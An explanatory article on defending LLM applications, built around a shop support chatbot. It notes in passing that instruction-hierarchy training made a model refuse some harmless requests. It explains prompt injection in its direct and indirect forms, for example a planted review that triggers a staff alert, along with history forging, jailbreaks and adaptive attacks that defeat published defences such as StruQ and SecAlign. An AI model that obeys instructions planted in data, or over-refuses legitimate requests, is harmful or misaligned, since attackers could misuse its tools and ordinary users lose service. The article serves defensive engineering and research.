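# Input sanitisation and server-side prompt construction: keeping users from writing an AI application's instructions

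## What goes into a prompt, and who can write each part?

Input sanitisation and server-side prompt construction are two safeguards for software that uses a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. The text that the model receives is its prompt. A customer who types one line into a chat window supplies only a small part of it. The application adds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and often documents it has looked up, and the model responds to the whole. Input sanitisation means cleaning what users send before it enters the prompt, and developers usually combine it with checks that reject bad input. Server-side prompt construction means the application assembles the entire prompt on its server, a computer the operator controls, and takes only the user's data from the client, the user's browser or app.

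Developers use input sanitisation and server-side prompt construction to guard against two kinds of failure. The first is prompt injection, in which text supplied as data acts as an instruction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of its list of risks to language-model applications, for the third year running, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The second is unreliable behaviour, in which a stale or garbled part of the prompt makes the application give wrong or inconsistent answers without any attack.

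### A shop's support chatbot

Consider an online shop with a support chatbot. The developer's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, are to answer questions about the shop's products, stay polite and never promise a refund. The chatbot can draw on a product database and on reviews that customers have posted. It also has one tool, which is an ordinary software function that the application can run at the model's request. This tool notifies the shop's staff when a customer needs to talk to a person. Real shops run chatbots like this. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) describes plugins that let a website owner with no special expertise set one up, feed it the site's product pages and connect it to a staff messaging service.

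Suppose a customer has already asked about delivery times and now wants to know whether a certain kettle is easy to clean. The application searches the product records and reviews for passages about the kettle and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Each part of the prompt that comes from a separate source is a prompt component. The table lists the components this chatbot may use, and its last column follows the order of authority in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave.

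| Prompt component | Who supplies it | Who can change it | How far the model should trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developer | The developer, and anyone else with access to the place where the shop stores it | Follow it, within the model provider's own rules |
| Description of the notification tool | The developer | The same people | Follow it as guidance on when and how to call the tool |
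| Product records | Shop staff, sometimes manufacturers | Staff with access to the database | Use them as facts, obey nothing in them |
| Customer reviews | Anyone who posts one | The reviewer and the shop's moderators | Use them as opinions, obey nothing in them |
| The customer's earlier messages | The customer | Nobody, once the customer has sent them | Follow them where the system prompt allows |
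| The chatbot's earlier replies | The model | Nobody, once the model has produced them | Use them as a record, with no authority |
| Results from the tool | The notification service | Whoever runs that service | Use them as facts, obey nothing in them |
| The customer's latest message | The customer | The customer, until sending it | Follow it where the system prompt allows |

The third column describes a shop whose developer was careful. A careless design can let a customer write any of the parts in the table. The shop's staff write the product records and strangers write the reviews, but this difference is easy to miss because one search may return both and the prompt may show them side by side.

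### Roles, and the single stream

Applications normally send a model its prompt as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source to the model. Kaya and colleagues give the usual roles: system for the developer's instructions, user for what the customer types, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for tool output. OpenAI reserves the system role for itself and gives the application's author a separate developer role, so the shop's system prompt would be a developer message in OpenAI's formats.

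When instructions conflict, the model should use the roles of the messages to decide which to follow. If the customer asks for a refund that the system prompt forbids the chatbot to promise, the chatbot should follow the system prompt. Under OpenAI's rules, assistant messages, tool messages and text that a user has quoted from elsewhere have no authority of their own, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless instructed otherwise in a message that has authority. The shop's developer could, for instance, tell the chatbot to follow the safety notices in the product records. These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow them.

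The application sets the role of each message, and the model cannot independently check it. Developers who use OpenAI's interface can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. This has legitimate uses, such as starting a reply with the opening characters of a data format so that the model keeps to that format. But it also means that a role correctly identifies a message's source only if the application assigned it correctly.

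Developers also mislabel their own text. Asaf Harari (2025), in *The security benefits of structuring your Azure OpenAI calls*, reports that Microsoft's researchers had noticed developers pasting their instructions into the user message, in front of the customer's words. They do this because a model tends to lose track of early instructions in a long conversation. The developer's text and the customer's then share one label, so neither the model nor any filter that inspects the message has a clear sign of where one ends and the other begins. Harari recommends repeating the instructions from time to time under the system role instead.

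Before a list of messages reaches the model, software flattens it into one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words in which a model handles text. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the format that the company's gpt-oss models use, describes how each message is laid out. An opening marker comes first, then the name of the role, a marker that ends this heading, the content of the message and a closing marker. The next message follows directly. The markers are reserved tokens, which the format uses only for structure. They reach the model as numbers, just as ordinary words do; the opening marker is number 200006.

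For the question about the kettle, the sequence might start with the system prompt, which ends with the description of the notification tool. The customer's question about delivery and the chatbot's answer would come next, each under its own role, followed by the kettle question and the passages that the search returned. The sequence would end with the opening marker and role name of an assistant message, with no content after them. The model continues from there, one token at a time, until it produces a token that ends its turn.

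If the customer asks for a person, the model writes a message to the notification tool instead of an answer. The application runs the tool, appends the result under the tool role and sends the whole sequence through the model again. It also appends each new question and resends the whole sequence. The model keeps no record of the conversation between runs, so the application has to supply the history each time. It therefore matters a good deal where the application stores that history.

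The formats differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, describes two models that were developed from the same original model but use different markers. Either one performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. The guide also explains that if a prompt lacks the final marker for the assistant's turn, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. This can happen because a chat model is still a program that continues a text, and the markers are part of that text.

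The model has to learn in training what the markers mean. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe what it should learn about each. A user label marks outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response. A tool label marks outside content that the model should take into account but never obey. An assistant label marks the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue from. An assistant message gives no orders, but a false one may still steer the reply because the model treats it as something it has already said. The labels and everything between them arrive in what Ye and colleagues call "a single continuous stream of tokens", with the developer's rules and a stranger's review in the same text.

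### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses in language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, defines the problem as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

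In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and needs only the ability to send messages. For example, a customer sends the shop's chatbot a message meant to override the system prompt, and the chatbot offers a discount the shop never authorised.

An indirect prompt injection arrives in content other than the user's message. Someone posts a review of the kettle that includes a sentence telling the chatbot to alert the staff to an emergency. Days later, another customer asks about the kettle, the search returns the review, and the model calls the notification tool. The attacker never used the chatbot, because the attack requires, in NIST's terms, control over a resource that the model will take in at run time. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text in the CV that asks for a favourable decision.

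The smuggled instruction can look harmless. The chatbot alerts the staff every day, and the same sentence would be a proper request from a customer in difficulty. Only its source makes it an attack, so recognising it depends on whether the model can identify where the text came from.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A jailbreak tries to get past the safety restrictions that the provider has built into the model. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of parties. Jailbreaking involves a provider and a user who wants to defeat the provider's safeguards, while prompt injection involves the provider, the developer of the application, and an untrusted user or outside source. Simon Willison, the software developer who gave prompt injection its name, argues in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*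 (2024) that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted text with untrusted text. A customer who tries to get the shop's chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is attempting a jailbreak, since the provider's rules forbid it everywhere. A customer who gets the chatbot to write a school essay has broken only the shop's rules, since the same request would be acceptable in a general-purpose assistant.

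Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's report wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition classes both jailbreaking and direct prompt injection as types of "direct prompting attack", its term for any attack by the main user of a system. Willison's narrower usage suits this subject better because the two safeguards concern text that an application joins together, and a jailbreak can arrive in an ordinary user message that the server has labelled and placed correctly.

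### Cleaning data and controlling write access

Three operations on input often go under the one name of sanitisation, and they do different things to the text.

Validation accepts or rejects input against a rule and leaves it unchanged. The shop's server refuses an order number that contains letters.

Sanitisation, in the strict sense, means changing the input to remove or neutralise dangerous content. For example, the server deletes invisible characters from a review before adding it to the prompt.

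Escaping rewrites characters so that a later stage reads them as plain text instead of structure. The chatbot's prompt might put each review between a pair of tags. These tags are delimiters, text that marks where one part of a prompt ends and another begins. If a reviewer types a closing tag, the server rewrites its angle brackets so that the review can't appear to end early.

The choice between validation and sanitisation matters to honest users. Someone whose order number fails validation can correct it and try again, but a reviewer whose text the server has silently altered may never find out. Escaping is meant to keep what the writer wrote while preventing it from being read as part of the surrounding format. Validation, sanitisation and escaping all work most naturally on features that a rule can name, such as length or particular characters, and an instruction in plain, polite English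 has no such feature to distinguish it.

Write access is the ability to create, change, reorder or delete a prompt component. Reading a component doesn't count, so a customer who gets the chatbot to recite its system prompt has not exercised write access. Supplying data for a slot doesn't count either. A slot is a marked place in the template, the prompt's fixed text, where the application inserts a value at run time. The person who reviewed the kettle chose the words of the review, but the server determines whether the review appears in a prompt, where it goes and which role it carries.

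Server-side prompt construction aims to leave users in that position. The customer's browser sends the new message and perhaps a conversation identifier, and the server supplies everything else, including the label that marks the message as a user's. If the browser sent the full list of messages with their roles, the customer would have write access to all of it, because people can alter whatever their browsers send. Input cleaning deals with the data that still has to come in. Shops need to think about that data separately because the malicious review reached the model by the route the developer intended for reviews, although its author never had write access to a prompt component.

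An application can also behave unreliably when nobody is trying to misuse it. Suppose the shop's web page holds a copy of the system prompt and sends it with each question. If the returns policy changed this week, a customer who has had the page open since last week will still get the old one. Keeping the only copy on the server lets the shop change the policy for every customer at once. A customer might also paste in part of an order confirmation that happens to contain the tag the prompt uses as a delimiter, and the model would then treat the text after the tag as the start of a different section. Escaping the pasted text prevents this.

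## Why can prompts not be protected in the way databases are?

Web developers have been able to prevent SQL injection completely for years because a database can receive a command and its data separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one text, so the same remedy does not work, and much of the research on prompt injection has looked for a substitute.

### A query with and without parameters

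Suppose the shop lets customers look up an order by surname. Applications send commands to most databases in a language called SQL, and a careless developer might build the command by pasting the surname between two quotation marks:

```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Jones'
```

The database reads this text and works out its structure. `SELECT` and `WHERE` belong to the command, and whatever stands between the quotation marks is a value to look for. Then a customer named O'Brien uses the page:

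```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in O'Brien is the same character as the closing quotation mark, so the database takes the value to be the letter O, tries to read the rest of the name as the next part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker can do this deliberately, following the quotation mark with a condition that is true of every row in the table, so that the page lists every customer's orders. David C notes that one innocent field on a web page can let an attacker extract or modify an entire database.

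The remedy is the parameterised query, which programmers also call a prepared statement. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the value will go:

```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The application sends this template as one argument and the surname as another. The database first parses the template, which contains none of the customer's text, as an instruction to read two columns from one table wherever the surname equals a value supplied later. It has finished reading commands by the time it handles the surname, so it cannot read the surname as a command and only compares it with the entries in that column. The apostrophe in O'Brien is now one more character to match. If the attacker sends the same text as before, the database searches for a customer with that entire text as a surname and finds nobody.

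A prompt template looks much the same. The shop's might contain the sentence "Summarise this review of the kettle", followed by a slot. But the application fills the slot before the model processes anything, and the model then handles the developer's sentence and the reviewer's sentences in one pass, rather than processing the instructions first and the data afterwards. Sending the review as a separate message under its own role does not restore the two stages, because all the messages still reach the model as one sequence.

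### Only a next token

David C argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because a model does not separate instructions from data as a database does. In a database, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A model predicts the most likely next token from all the text so far, whether that text comes from a review or the system prompt. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. In his view, training a model to prefer real instructions, or marking the data for it, only adds the concept of an instruction on top of a technology that inherently lacks it.

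David C instead describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, the shop's chatbot has permission to notify the staff, so a stranger without that permission could post a malicious review that tricks the chatbot into notifying them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that a model stays confusable whatever they do. He says its owners should therefore plan for the remaining risk, use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, and choose another technology if they can't tolerate that risk.

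He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because websites had come to depend on databases before most took precautions. Companies are now adding language models to applications at a similar stage of understanding. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, still called the problem unsolved in June 2026. Fogel gave the same reason, that nothing reliably enforces a privilege boundary between the system prompt, the user's query and retrieved content.

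The argument shows that a model's design does not guarantee the separation, but not how closely a model could learn to approximate it. A human assistant who opens the post also takes in requests and information through the same pair of eyes, yet rarely sends money because a stranger's letter asks for it. Partial defences are therefore possible, which raises the questions of whether they are worth having and how good the existing ones are.

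### Is a 99% defence worth having?

Parameterised queries, correctly applied, protect against SQL injection completely. If a developer forgets one and somebody reports it, correcting that query restores complete protection. Willison (2025) uses this example to reject the claim that no security measure is perfect, which people often make to defend imperfect measures against prompt injection. He argues that if parameterised queries were only 99% effective, nothing that people do online with a relational database would be safe.

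The arithmetic supports him where an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance that at least one works. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker's chance is usually higher because attackers learn from their failures. A developer can also find a missing parameter in database code and correct it. When a model follows instructions in a malicious review, no single line of code is at fault, and the same attack can still work in other words after that review is blocked.

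David C accepts all this and still recommends layering partial measures. Marking external text as data makes an attack harder to write, and an attacker who needs many attempts leaves traces, such as failed tool calls, which may show the operator that somebody is refining an attack. He warns against relying on a deny-list of known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and against any product whose vendor promises to "stop" prompt injection.

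The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the value of a partial defence depends on how much harm a successful attack can do. The shop's chatbot can only alert the staff, so a defence that stops 99 malicious reviews in 100 spares them nearly all the false alarms, and the one that gets through wastes a few minutes of their time. If the chatbot could issue refunds or read other customers' addresses, one successful attack would be enough to do serious damage, and Willison's standard would be the right one.

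### Marking the data

The simplest partial defence changes how the data looks and leaves the model as it is. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of doing this, all developed at Microsoft. In each, the application transforms the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains the transformation and tells the model not to follow instructions in the transformed text. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces the spaces between words with a marker. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, producing an unreadable string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode.

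Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on OpenAI's GPT models, the newest of them from June 2023. They used a thousand synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful if the model replied with the keyword instead of doing its task. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to summarise the documents, a warning in the system prompt barely reduced the attack success rate. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it from roughly 50% to 3.1%, and encoding brought it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes in its ordinary work when it had to decode the text first, while GPT-4 still performed well.

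"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" advises against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the delimiter can type it. For datamarking, it suggests a fresh random marker for each request. A marker of five characters drawn from a set of thirty has about 24 million possible values, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess it, even after reading the whole system prompt.

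They admitted that they did not clearly understand why inserting markers into untrusted text works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of its own experiments, suggests that markers inserted into an email mainly broke up the tokens of the attack phrases, so the model was less likely to recognise them as instructions. This falls short of the model distinguishing trusted text from untrusted text. Google also estimated that the markers roughly double the number of tokens in the untrusted parts of a prompt.

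Hines and colleagues compared spotlighting to a stage in telephone history. Early networks carried control signals and voices on the same line, and engineers separated them by giving the signals their own frequencies. This prevented accidents, but people soon learned to play the right tones into the receiver and make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a model with a separate channel for instructions, but saw no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

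### Training the separation in

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to build the closest equivalent to that channel. In *StruQ*, they proposed that applications give a model the prompt and the data as separate inputs, just as a prepared statement gives a database a template and a value. They called this a structured query. Sizhe Chen, the first author, also led the later work on SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveTokens.

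StruQ has two parts. The first is a front end, ordinary software that joins the prompt and the data in a fixed format with reserved tokens as delimiters. Before joining them, it deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter can bring together the two halves of another. This part enforces a strict rule, as database protections do, so the data contains no genuine delimiter whatever an attacker writes.

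The second part is a model trained to treat the two sides differently. Chen and colleagues started from models that could only continue text and taught them to follow instructions, using a standard set of examples, each with an instruction, a good answer and sometimes data to work on. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the data wherever there was any, sometimes after a fake answer and fake delimiters to make the first task look finished. The correct answer always followed the instruction in the prompt and ignored the one in the data, and training adjusted the model's parameters to make that answer more probable.

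With the defence in place, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Without it, a fake answer with the real delimiters had succeeded 96% of the time. Delimiters that nearly matched the real ones worked about as well against the undefended models. The filter let these near-matches through, but the training cut their success rate to at most 1%.

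Automated attacks succeeded more often. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's desired output more likely when added to the malicious instruction. It still succeeded in 58% of the examples on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

Separating prompt from data suits a program that summarises documents. It suits a chatbot less well, because a customer's message can contain instructions the chatbot should follow, but not unconditionally. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction when it is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to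 sell a car for a dollar.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples for instructions that fit with higher-ranking ones and for instructions that conflict with them. For those that fit, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across the levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For those that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. For web searches, they treated every instruction in a search result as illegitimate, and they trained a second model to produce attacks by rewarding it whenever it confused the first.

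The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better than one without this training. The largest gain was 63%, for attempts to extract the system prompt. Resistance also rose by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. Writing the hierarchy into the system prompt as a set of rules helped far less than training on it. The trained model did refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking into five levels and uses a training signal that penalises more serious violations more heavily.

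Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought they knew why StruQ gave way to automated attacks. Its training made the wanted answer more probable but never showed the model what to avoid. A model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of another. SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an input with an injected instruction, the wanted answer, and the unwanted answer that obeys the injection. The quantity that training reduces, known as the loss, is:

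```text
loss = −log σ( β × [gain(wanted) − gain(unwanted)] )

gain(answer) = log p(answer) − log p₀(answer)
```

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls only if the wanted answer becomes more probable relative to the unwanted one. Measuring both probabilities against their starting values discourages the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

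Handwritten attacks on the resulting models never succeeded. The strongest automated attacks succeeded 1% of the time on a Mistral model and 8% on a Llama 3 model, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. Chen and colleagues tried a simple handwritten attack on GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. The attack succeeded 1% of the time, but they could not run automated attacks because they did not have the model's parameters.

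*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the SecAlign method to larger models that use tools. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained that way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. When asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply. It completed 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools.

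Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data, and the share of completed tasks rose to 84.5%. They also replaced the example answers, which an older model had written, with answers from the model being trained, so that training would not change its style needlessly. The attack success rate fell from 14.7% for the undefended model to 1.9% on AgentDojo's standard attacks, and from 99.7% to 4% on a benchmark of shorter tasks.

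All this training has to happen before the developer receives the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, developed a defence that the developer can switch on and off. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. They froze the model, placed five new embeddings that correspond to no word in front of the input, and adjusted only those numbers, using the same training signal as StruQ. The resulting values are about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so a warning written in words is unlikely to have the same effect.

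The five tokens reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to an average of 0.24% across four small models, on a benchmark of 31,000 examples. The attack success rate was between 0.20% and 0.51% for fully trained models, and above 11% for defences that rely on wording. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave out the tokens and use the original model.

### Attackers who know the defence

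Nearly all the low figures come from attacks that predated the defence or took no account of it. Most early results for StruQ and SecAlign also came from a single malicious request, to print one fixed word. Both did worse when *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested them on two other benchmarks.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The team's automated methods generated a text, tested it on the defended system, kept what worked best and tried again. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended systems by hand. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although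 most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked the defences SecAlign and StruQ with full access to the models' parameters. Earlier automated attacks had searched for text that makes the attacker's desired output likely. Their attack first searches for text that shifts the model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) towards the malicious instruction and away from everything else.

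| Defence | Training signal | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Who ran the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | None; the prompt explains the marking | About 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| StruQ | The wanted answer | At most 2% | Every case tried | Nasr and colleagues |
| SecAlign | The wanted answer over the unwanted one | 0% | 57.5% on Llama 3, 77.5% on Mistral | Pandya and colleagues |
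| Meta-SecAlign | As SecAlign, with varied positions and the model's own answers | About 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| DefensiveTokens | The wanted answer, adjusting five embeddings only | 0.24% | 48.8% | Chen and colleagues |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues say they attacked a form of spotlighting that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so datamarking and encoding might hold up better. The instruction hierarchy is missing from the table because Pandya and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's closed implementation. They think it relies on the same principle as the two systems they broke.

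Most of the texts that got past StruQ, a trained defence, imitated a system prompt in ordinary words. The filter had nothing to remove, because a sentence can sound like a developer's instruction without containing a reserved token. Against SecAlign, another trained defence, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could add more text. On Llama 3, the success rate was 20% with twenty added tokens, 57.5% with twenty-five and 72.5% with thirty-five. The original evaluation had stopped at twenty. A reviewer on the shop's website can easily write more than thirty-five tokens.

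These figures are for a determined attacker. Pandya and colleagues needed the model's parameters, which anyone can download for an open model but customers of a closed model never see. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and many attempts, with feedback after each. Someone who posts a single review and never sees the chatbot's reply lacks these advantages, and a defence that stops fixed attacks will probably stop most such attackers. But a customer can open the chatbot, ask about their own review and revise it until the attack works. The low figures are a fair guide to careless attackers, but a developer with something valuable to protect should plan around the high ones.

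### What a role label rests on

A server that assembles the whole prompt can enforce some things as strictly as a database does. It can ensure that the review arrives under the label for outside content and that nothing in it becomes a reserved token. Research on training assumes these protections are in place. In their work on Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the trusted messages, their roles or the library that builds the input, so their results don't apply if a user can change any of these.

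How the model treats a label depends on a learned preference. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) traces this preference to two sources. Providers deliberately train models to prioritise privileged roles, and ordinary training data reinforces the habit because it now includes many recorded conversations in which the model nearly always followed the system prompt. The learned preference can match the trainers' intended rule only loosely. The Llama model that ignored its user, for example, had learned to ignore the instruction at the end rather than instructions in the data, as its trainers wanted.

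The preference also makes a wrong label more dangerous. A model trained to give more weight to system messages gives that weight to any text with the system label, whoever wrote it. If the shop's server passes on a message from a customer's browser as a system message, the training that should protect the shop gives the customer's text extra weight instead. *When Context Gets Root* therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement, and the model cannot meet it for the application.

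## How does a server build a prompt that users cannot rewrite?

A server that has to label every message correctly should take very little from the customer's browser. Suppose the shop also has a menu that offers brief or detailed answers. The request with the kettle question then needs only three fields:

```json
{
  "conversation_id": "c-7f3a91",
  "text": "Is the kettle easy to clean?",
  "style": "brief"
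}
```

The server builds the prompt from this request and its own records. The pseudocode below leaves out the error messages and the loop that runs the notification tool:

```python
STYLES = {
    "brief":    "Answer in one or two sentences.",
    "detailed": "Explain each answer step by step.",
}

def handle_chat(request):
    customer = authenticate(request.session)
    data = parse(request.body, fields=["conversation_id", "text", "style"])
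    conversation = store.find(data.conversation_id, owner=customer)
    template = prompts.load("support", version=12)
    passages = search_products_and_reviews(data.text)

    messages = [system(template.fill(style=STYLES[data.style]))]
    messages += conversation.messages
    messages += [user(data.text), tool(passages)]

    reply = call_model(MODEL, messages, tools=TOOLS)
    conversation.save(user(data.text), tool(passages), assistant(reply))
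    return reply
```

The server first identifies the customer from a session cookie, a random value that it gave the browser earlier and that the browser returns with each request. The cookie doesn't show what caused the browser to send the request, so a malicious page in another tab can post a question in the customer's name, as Pydantic's *UI Event Streams* warns. Pydantic AI, Pydantic's Python library for building applications on language models, accepts only requests in the JSON data format, because a browser must get the server's permission before sending one from another site.

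Next, `parse` rejects any request that contains fields other than the three in its list. `find` searches only this customer's conversations, so a search using an identifier copied from another customer returns nothing. Microsoft's *Security considerations*, a guide for developers who connect web pages to AI agents, advises generating such identifiers on the server from secure random values so that nobody can guess them.

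The server then loads a fixed version of the template, fills its slot, and adds the stored history, the new question and the passages from the search. The functions `system`, `user`, `tool` and `assistant` give each message its role. Whatever the customer types goes through `user`, so a question that begins with the word "system" still arrives as a user message, as long as nothing in it becomes a reserved token. After the model replies, the server saves the new messages as history for the next request.

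The table lists the fields that a client must never set.

| Field | Where the server gets it | What a user could do by setting it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Its own code, which labels all incoming text as the user's | Give a message the authority of the developer |
| System text | The template | Replace the shop's rules |
| Tool definitions | A fixed list in the code | Hide instructions in a tool's description |
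| Model | The application's configuration | Pick a more expensive model, or one that resists attacks less well |
| Earlier turns | The conversation store | Invent things the chatbot said or did |
| Application state, such as the contents of a basket | The shop's database | Smuggle in instructions as if they were facts |

AG-UI, a protocol for connecting web pages to AI agents, instead lets the client send messages in any role, along with tools and state. Microsoft therefore advises against letting browsers reach an AG-UI server directly. It recommends putting another server in between, which takes limited input from the user and writes the protocol's messages itself. A shop can run `handle_chat` on that server and keep its existing chat software.

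### Letting users choose from a list

The customer's menu choice affects the system prompt, but none of the customer's text goes into it. The server uses the word `brief` to look up a sentence that the developer wrote. If a request contains a style that is not in the list, the lookup fails and the server stops processing the request. The list of styles is an allowlist, a complete list of the values that a program accepts.

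Developers often skip this step, but software can catch the mistake. GitHub's CodeQL searches source code for security flaws. *System prompt injection* explains a CodeQL rule that finds places where user data can reach a system prompt or a tool's description. GitHub rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

In GitHub's example, an assistant can take on a persona. The application reads the persona from the web address and appends it to a system prompt that ends with "Act as a". The developer expects a word such as "pirate", but anyone can put a whole paragraph in the address, and the model receives all of it under the system role.

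The developer can fix this by moving the persona into a user message and using the system prompt to instruct the model to adopt that persona but follow no other instructions in the message. Users can still invent any persona, but the protection now depends on the model obeying the system prompt, and adaptive attacks have shown that models don't do this reliably.

GitHub's alternative is an allowlist of three personas: pirate, teacher and poet. The server returns an error for anything else. This works even if the model behaves badly, because the system prompt has only three possible versions, and the developer can read and test each one. Each new menu multiplies the number of versions, but a program can still test all 24 combinations of three personas, two styles and four languages.

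User input should also be kept out of tool descriptions. In another of GitHub's examples, an application writes the user's chosen topic into the description of its lookup tool. The repaired version has a fixed description that names three permitted topics, and the user's words stay in a user message. The tool checks the topic again when it runs, since the model fills in that value and may get it wrong.

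An allowlist can't cover values that nobody knows in advance, such as a customer's name or a request for a particular tone, so these belong in a user message too. To offer custom instructions, a shop can store them in the customer's account and have the server add them under the user role, below the shop's own rules.

### When the browser sends the whole conversation

Many ready-made chat pages send the full conversation with every question, including each message's role, so developers who use them have to decide which parts to trust. Pydantic AI has a setting for the system prompt, which defaults to `server`. In that mode, according to Pydantic, the library deletes any system messages from the browser and puts the developer's system prompt at the start of the conversation. In `client` mode, the library keeps the browser's system messages and leaves out the developer's system prompt.

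After deleting the false system messages, the server may also need to add the real one, which can be missing from the history. A chat page usually stores only what it displays, the customer's questions and the chatbot's answers, so a history rebuilt from that copy contains no system prompt. Pydantic AI normally adds the system prompt only to a new conversation and assumes an existing history already includes it. The application then runs without its system prompt and reports no error, as Pydantic's *Reinject System Prompt* warns.

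A developer who tests only single questions would miss this fault. The first question of each conversation has no history, so the library adds the system prompt and the chatbot behaves properly. The chatbot loses the rule about refunds from the second question onwards.

The library has a component that restores a missing system prompt. By default, this component does nothing if it finds any system message in the history, which suits an application that stores its own history. But if the history comes from a browser, a customer could keep the shop's rules out by supplying their own system message. To prevent this, the developer needs to switch on an option that removes existing system messages first, and the `server` mode does this automatically.

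Even then, the customer controls the rest of the history. Pydantic AI has a separate setting for earlier messages, and its default is `client`. A developer who keeps both defaults protects the system prompt but accepts whatever the browser sends as the chatbot's earlier answers and tool results. Sending false versions of these is called history forging.

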